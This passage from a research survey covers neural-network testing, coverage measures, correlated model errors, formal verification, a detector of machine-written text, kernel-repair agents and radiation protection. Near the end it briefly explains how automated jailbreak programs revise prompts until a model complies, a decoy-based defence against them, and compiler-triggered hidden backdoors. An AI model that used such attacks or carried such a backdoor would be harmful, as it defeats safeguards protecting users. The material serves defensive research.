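Most of the correlations with errors were weak, so the study is better evidence that coverage is unreliable than that it does harm. Some of the negative results may also come from the method itself. When the team put more weight on varied activity, fooling the network counted for less in the search, and the average success rate fell from 65% with no weight to 35% with the largest. DeepXplore's coverage term similarly lowered the number of disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues write, "We do not claim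 that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

Other researchers have tried to build better measures. A prominent one, NLC, has no threshold and measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary and how the neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. The designers of NLC proposed skipping any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling them changed it by up to 10.42%. Neuron coverage has neither problem, and because it can't exceed 100%, it gives testers a definite target.

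Kim and colleagues also question how researchers judge these measures. A test set made up of odd cases can expose many errors while covering little of the network, so there is no reason to expect coverage to match the number of errors exposed. Studies of coverage have also mostly used adversarial examples as the errors to find, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did, but developers face other faults, such as mistakes in the training code or badly chosen settings. Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage measures on real faults or on faults that researchers plant, but nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real ones. The negative results of 2020 therefore do not show how well coverage would do against the faults that developers meet in practice.

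Results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They started with texts that a model handled correctly and altered them slightly. Changing "How" to "Htow" in one question did not affect the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced an error. Across all measures, adding the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the harmless ones. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the texts were new. It was better at measuring variety. It rose as expected with more varied texts in 26 of 33 setups and with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the search for errors helped slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The largest model tested has about seven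 billion weights, so the results may not apply to today's much larger models.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more favorable to coverage criteria. It reports significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The paper uses these differences to detect attacks and to decide which tests to run first. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' findings, since coverage can show that an input is unusual without showing that the model's answer is wrong.

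### How often models make the same mistake

DeepXplore can't detect an error that all the networks share, because then they don't disagree. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this but didn't think it was a significant problem in practice. They argued that developers build and train most networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The networks in the DeepXplore experiments were not very independent. The three in each group learned from the same dataset, and two of the three ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, are versions of one design. DeepXplore still found many inputs on which these related networks disagreed, but the search fails if the networks are too similar. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed about 257 steps on average when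 the sets differed by 10,000 images.

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how many mistakes networks share, because counting disagreements can't reveal this. Recent studies of language models have used such questions on a large scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. As models improve, comparing them may therefore catch a smaller share of their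 remaining mistakes.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random guessing underestimates how often models will fail together by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Their 38 models still failed together more often than expected. They also measured how similar two models' ordinary writing was by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared between their texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. This suggests that testers should compare models that differ in more than name, though Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

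These studies concern language models answering questions, and the rates may differ for networks that steer cars or detect malware. Still, they give reason to doubt that separately built networks rarely share mistakes.

Shared mistakes harm majority voting more than error detection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Whenever one model is right and another is wrong, they disagree, so comparing all 15 would miss errors on at most 1.6% of the questions. The comparison would not show which answer was right, though, and a majority vote would often pick the wrong one. DeepXplore compared only three networks at a time in its main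 experiments, so shared mistakes could more easily go unnoticed. Its retraining experiment took its labels from a majority vote.

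## Later work on proofs, language models and hardware faults

DeepXplore can find errors in a neural network, but it can't show that none remain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input, not the whole set of inputs that a system may receive. Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. In 2017 and 2018, Yang, Pei, Jana and others built VeriVis, ReluVal and Neurify to do this.

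### Trying every version of an image

The simplest way to prove something about every input is to try them all. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) did this with VeriVis in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, for changes such as rotating a photograph or making it brighter. There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but pixels sit at whole-number positions, so most small differences in angle disappear when the computer rounds. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, VeriVis has to try at most 95,496 angles. If the network gives the same answer for all of them, no rotation in that range can change its answer for that photograph. The size of the network hardly matters, because VeriVis uses only its outputs. The team compared the method to model checking, which Yang had used in FiSC.

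VeriVis tested 15 vision systems, including five commercial services, with twelve kinds of image change and found thousands of violations. According to the abstract, it verified about 31.7% of the test images on average. That figure matches the average of four results for a single network, MobileNet, each for a different change, such as mirroring. Each of these changes produces only three or four new images, so on average MobileNet changed its answer on at least one of them for about two thirds of the photographs. An image counts as verified if the system's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

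### Calculating with ranges

Testing every possible input is impractical if each pixel can vary independently. If each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit can take only three values, the number of possible pictures is 375 digits long. ReluVal therefore calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once. Shiqi Wang, Pei, Justin Whitehouse, Yang and Jana presented it in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018).

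ReluVal is for networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, a function called ReLU. Here is a tiny network with one input and two such neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1. Then x + 2 lies between 2 and 3, and x + 1 lies between 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. Plain interval arithmetic finds the lowest possible difference by subtracting the largest second term from the smallest first term, and the highest by doing the opposite:

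lowest: 2 − 2 = 0

highest: 3 − 1 = 2

These bounds are correct but too loose. The first term is 2 only when x is 0, and the second is 2 only when x is 1, so f(x) can never be 0. ReluVal avoids the problem by keeping the formulas, so that the shared x cancels:

(x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1

The output is always exactly 1. The symbolic bounds are tight enough to prove that f(x) stays below 1.5, but the plain bounds are not.

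This breaks down when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because no single linear formula then gives its output. ReluVal falls back on plain numbers for that neuron. Let x run from −2 to 0 in the same network. Now x + 1 runs from −1 to 1, and ReluVal records only that the second ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1:

lower bound: (x + 2) − 1, which is at least −1

upper bound: (x + 2) − 0, which is at most 2

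The true range is 0 to 1. To get a tighter estimate, ReluVal cuts the range of x in half and repeats the calculation on each half. For x between −2 and −1, the second ReLU always outputs zero, so f(x) = x + 2, which lies between 0 and 1. For x between −1 and 0, the formulas cancel again and f(x) = 1. Together, the halves give the exact range. One cut is enough here because it happens to fall where the second ReLU switches on, but a larger network usually needs many cuts.

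ReluVal's bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, so a property that holds for the bounds holds for the network. To keep this true, ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the bounds are inconclusive, it runs the network on the midpoint of the range. If that point violates the property, ReluVal reports it as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the range again, starting with the input variable that most influences the output. The pieces don't depend on each other, so many processor cores can work on them at once.

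### Aircraft collision avoidance

In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested ReluVal mainly on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". One property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

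ReluVal gave an answer for all fifteen properties the team tried. The team compared it with Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, which relies on a solver for logical constraints. For the "clear of conflict" property, ReluVal took about four hours, while Reluplex had no answer after more than five days.

The paper reports that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, with a median of 107 times. It was only 5% faster on one property and 24,580 times faster on another. Over all fifteen properties, Reluplex ran for at least 420 hours and ReluVal for 49, a factor of about 8.5. This overall speedup is much smaller than the average because ReluVal gained little on some of the properties that took longest.

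The team also measured how much a search without guarantees can miss. In 40 cases where a network violated a property, they compared ReluVal with a standard attack that follows gradients from random starting points. ReluVal found violations in all 40 cases, while the attack found them in 24 with 50 starting points and in only 6 with 10.

ReluVal did less well on networks with many inputs. On a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, it proved that 956 of 1,000 images were safe if each pixel could change by one brightness level, and 721 if each could change by two. For larger changes, the number soon fell towards zero. Halving the range of every input gives 32 pieces for ACAS Xu but 2⁷⁸⁴ for these images.

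### Larger networks

The same five researchers addressed this in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) with Neurify, which made two changes. When the input to a ReLU can have either sign, Neurify encloses the output between two parallel sloping lines instead of falling back on plain numbers. If the input z runs from −1 to 1, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. In the example above, with x between −2 and 0, this gives bounds of 0 to 1.5 without any splitting, compared with ReluVal's −1 to 2.

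If the bounds are still too loose, Neurify splits neurons instead of inputs. It picks an influential neuron whose sign is uncertain and treats the positive and negative cases separately. There are usually few such neurons, so this works better than splitting hundreds of input ranges. The paper reports an average 20-fold speedup over ReluVal on ACAS Xu, but the fifteen speedups in its table average about 16 and range from 0.8 to 45.

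Neurify could also handle a self-driving network with 10,276 ReLUs and 30,000 inputs, but only for small changes to the image. The property was that the steering angle should shift by less than 30 degrees, a generous limit. The team used ten images and allowed up to an hour for each check. When each pixel could change independently by one brightness level, Neurify proved the property for five images and ran out of time on the rest. It proved the property for one image at two levels and for none at five. When all pixels changed together, it proved the property for all ten images for brightness changes of up to ten levels.

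Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, still combines linear bounds with splitting, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It runs on graphics processors and can work on tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used it to prove properties of image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

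Verifiers also compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven in 2026. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), but some of its problems let only a single pixel change, and its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool has proved much about it. The contest also includes transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, cut the networks to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The contest still uses ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each network and property. ReluVal had needed almost an hour per network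 on its slowest ACAS Xu property.

Size is one limit on these proofs. Another is that most proofs about image networks cover only small changes to particular pictures and don't extend to new photographs. Someone also still has to decide which properties matter.

### Work on language models

All these networks are tiny next to large language models, and Yang's work on language models relies on experiments instead of proofs. He built Raidar, the detector of machine-written text, with Chengzhi Mao, Carl Vondrick and Hao Wang, and they presented it in 2024. Raidar asks a language model to rewrite a passage and counts how many characters have to change to turn the original into the new version. Suppose a passage has 1,000 characters. If the model changes 80 of them, a machine probably wrote the passage, and if it changes 400, a person probably did. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

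The likely reason is that a model's own writing already has the wording that models tend to produce, so there is little left to improve. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) suggests that a model should change its own writing even less than another model's, which could reveal which model wrote a text. Raidar needs only the rewritten text, not the model's internal probabilities, so it can use commercial chatbots. In *Counter Turing Test ($CT^2$)* (2024), other researchers tried Raidar on Hindi, using a small open model for the rewriting.

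Later research gives reasons for caution about detectors in general. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) describes paraphrasing as a significant threat to their accuracy. *DetectZoo* (2026) compared texts that models had generated, expanded, polished or rewritten, and the rewritten ones were the hardest to detect. Neither finding measures Raidar itself, but mixed authorship is an obvious difficulty for its method. If a student writes an essay and has a chatbot polish it, a second chatbot may make few changes to it, even though the ideas and most of the work are the student's.

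Yang has also worked on protecting language models from jailbreaks. Some attackers use a program that sends a prompt, evaluates the reply, and revises the prompt until the model produces something harmful. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025), which Yang coauthored, describes a defense against these programs called ProAct. When the model refuses a request, ProAct sends a fake reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, so the attacking program stops searching.

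Yang reports that ProAct lowers the success rate of attacks by up to 94%, and to zero when combined with other defenses, without making the model less useful. The method depends on fooling the program that judges the replies, so it should work less well against a person who reads them or a program that checks whether the information is real.

Yang has also worked on attacks, including automated ones that test the safeguards of language models. In another study, he and his coauthors showed that the compilers that prepare neural networks for particular hardware can change a model's behavior enough to activate a hidden backdoor.

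### Repairing the Linux kernel

Yang's early work found bugs in the Linux kernel, and some of his recent work uses language models to fix such bugs. His group's *kAgent* (2025) starts from a crash report and a small program that triggers the crash. The agent reads the logs, guesses at a cause, edits the code, rebuilds the kernel and runs the program again to check the fix. If the kernel still crashes, the agent revises its guess based on the result.

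The team tested kAgent on 279 kernel bugs that developers had already fixed. Yang puts its success rate at 54.5% when it has to find the faulty code itself and 65% when it is told which file to change. But a patch that stops a crash isn't always a good repair, since it might disable the feature that caused the crash.

Old bugs also make a doubtful test, because a language model may have seen the developers' fixes during training. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), another paper that Yang co-wrote, therefore introduces a benchmark that keeps adding new crashes from public bug reports. One edition contains 534. The benchmark compares results on bugs from before and after a model's training data end, and Yang describes the difference as sizable. It also scores whether an agent found the right code and how closely its patch resembles the human one. Letting agents run their patched kernels and see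 the outcome raised the rate of resolved crashes by 25%, according to the paper. (Yang's own summary says 29%.)

### Protecting computers from radiation

Even correct software can fail if the hardware does. Radiation in space can flip a bit in a processor, which may silently change a result. It can also cause a small short circuit that eventually burns out the chip. Chips hardened against radiation are expensive and decades behind ordinary ones in computing power, so many spacecraft now carry ordinary chips. *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space* (Wang, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Radshield, which protects these chips with software alone. Yang developed it with Haoda Wang and Asaf Cidon at Columbia, Steven Myint and Vandi Verma at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Yonatan Winetraub of the company Aptos Orbital.

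The usual protection against flipped bits is to run a calculation three times in sequence and take a majority vote. Running the copies at the same time on different processor cores is faster, but the cores share a cache, a small fast memory that often has no error correction. If radiation corrupts a value in the cache, all three copies may read it and agree on the same wrong answer. DeepXplore similarly misses mistakes that all the networks it compares share. Radshield schedules the copies so that they never use the same cached data at the same time. It clears data from the cache after use and gives each copy its own version of anything they all need often, such as an encryption key.

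On one image-matching task, this cut the running time from 2,514 seconds to 1,019. The team deliberately flipped bits in 20 runs of each version. Three runs without protection silently gave wrong results, while none did with Radshield, although one crashed. But their tool couldn't flip bits in the cache, so the experiment didn't test the danger the scheduling is meant to prevent.

Short circuits are hard to notice because they may add only 0.07 amperes, while a busy processor's normal current can vary between 1.7 and 4.5 amperes. Radshield checks for them when the computer is idle and its current is steady. It predicts the current from measures of activity, such as how many instructions the processor is completing, and restarts the power if the measured current exceeds the prediction by more than 0.055 amperes for over three seconds. A short circuit takes about five minutes to destroy a chip,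 so Radshield pauses long jobs for three seconds every three minutes to check.

In 960 hours of ground tests that used extra current to simulate short circuits, Radshield missed none of them. An earlier machine learning method that used only current measurements missed 35%. The team expects about one unnecessary restart every 22 hours, which they consider acceptable because the alternative may be losing the spacecraft.

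The protection against flipped bits now runs on NASA's Perseverance rover, according to Radshield's *Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*. It protects a program that works out the rover's position by matching images against a map. The program takes 26% of the time that the older version needed on radiation-hardened hardware. The short-circuit detector runs on a small satellite in Earth orbit, but it only observes and can't yet restart anything. Neither had detected a radiation error when the team wrote the paper, so the evidence that Radshield catches such errors still comes from tests on the ground.
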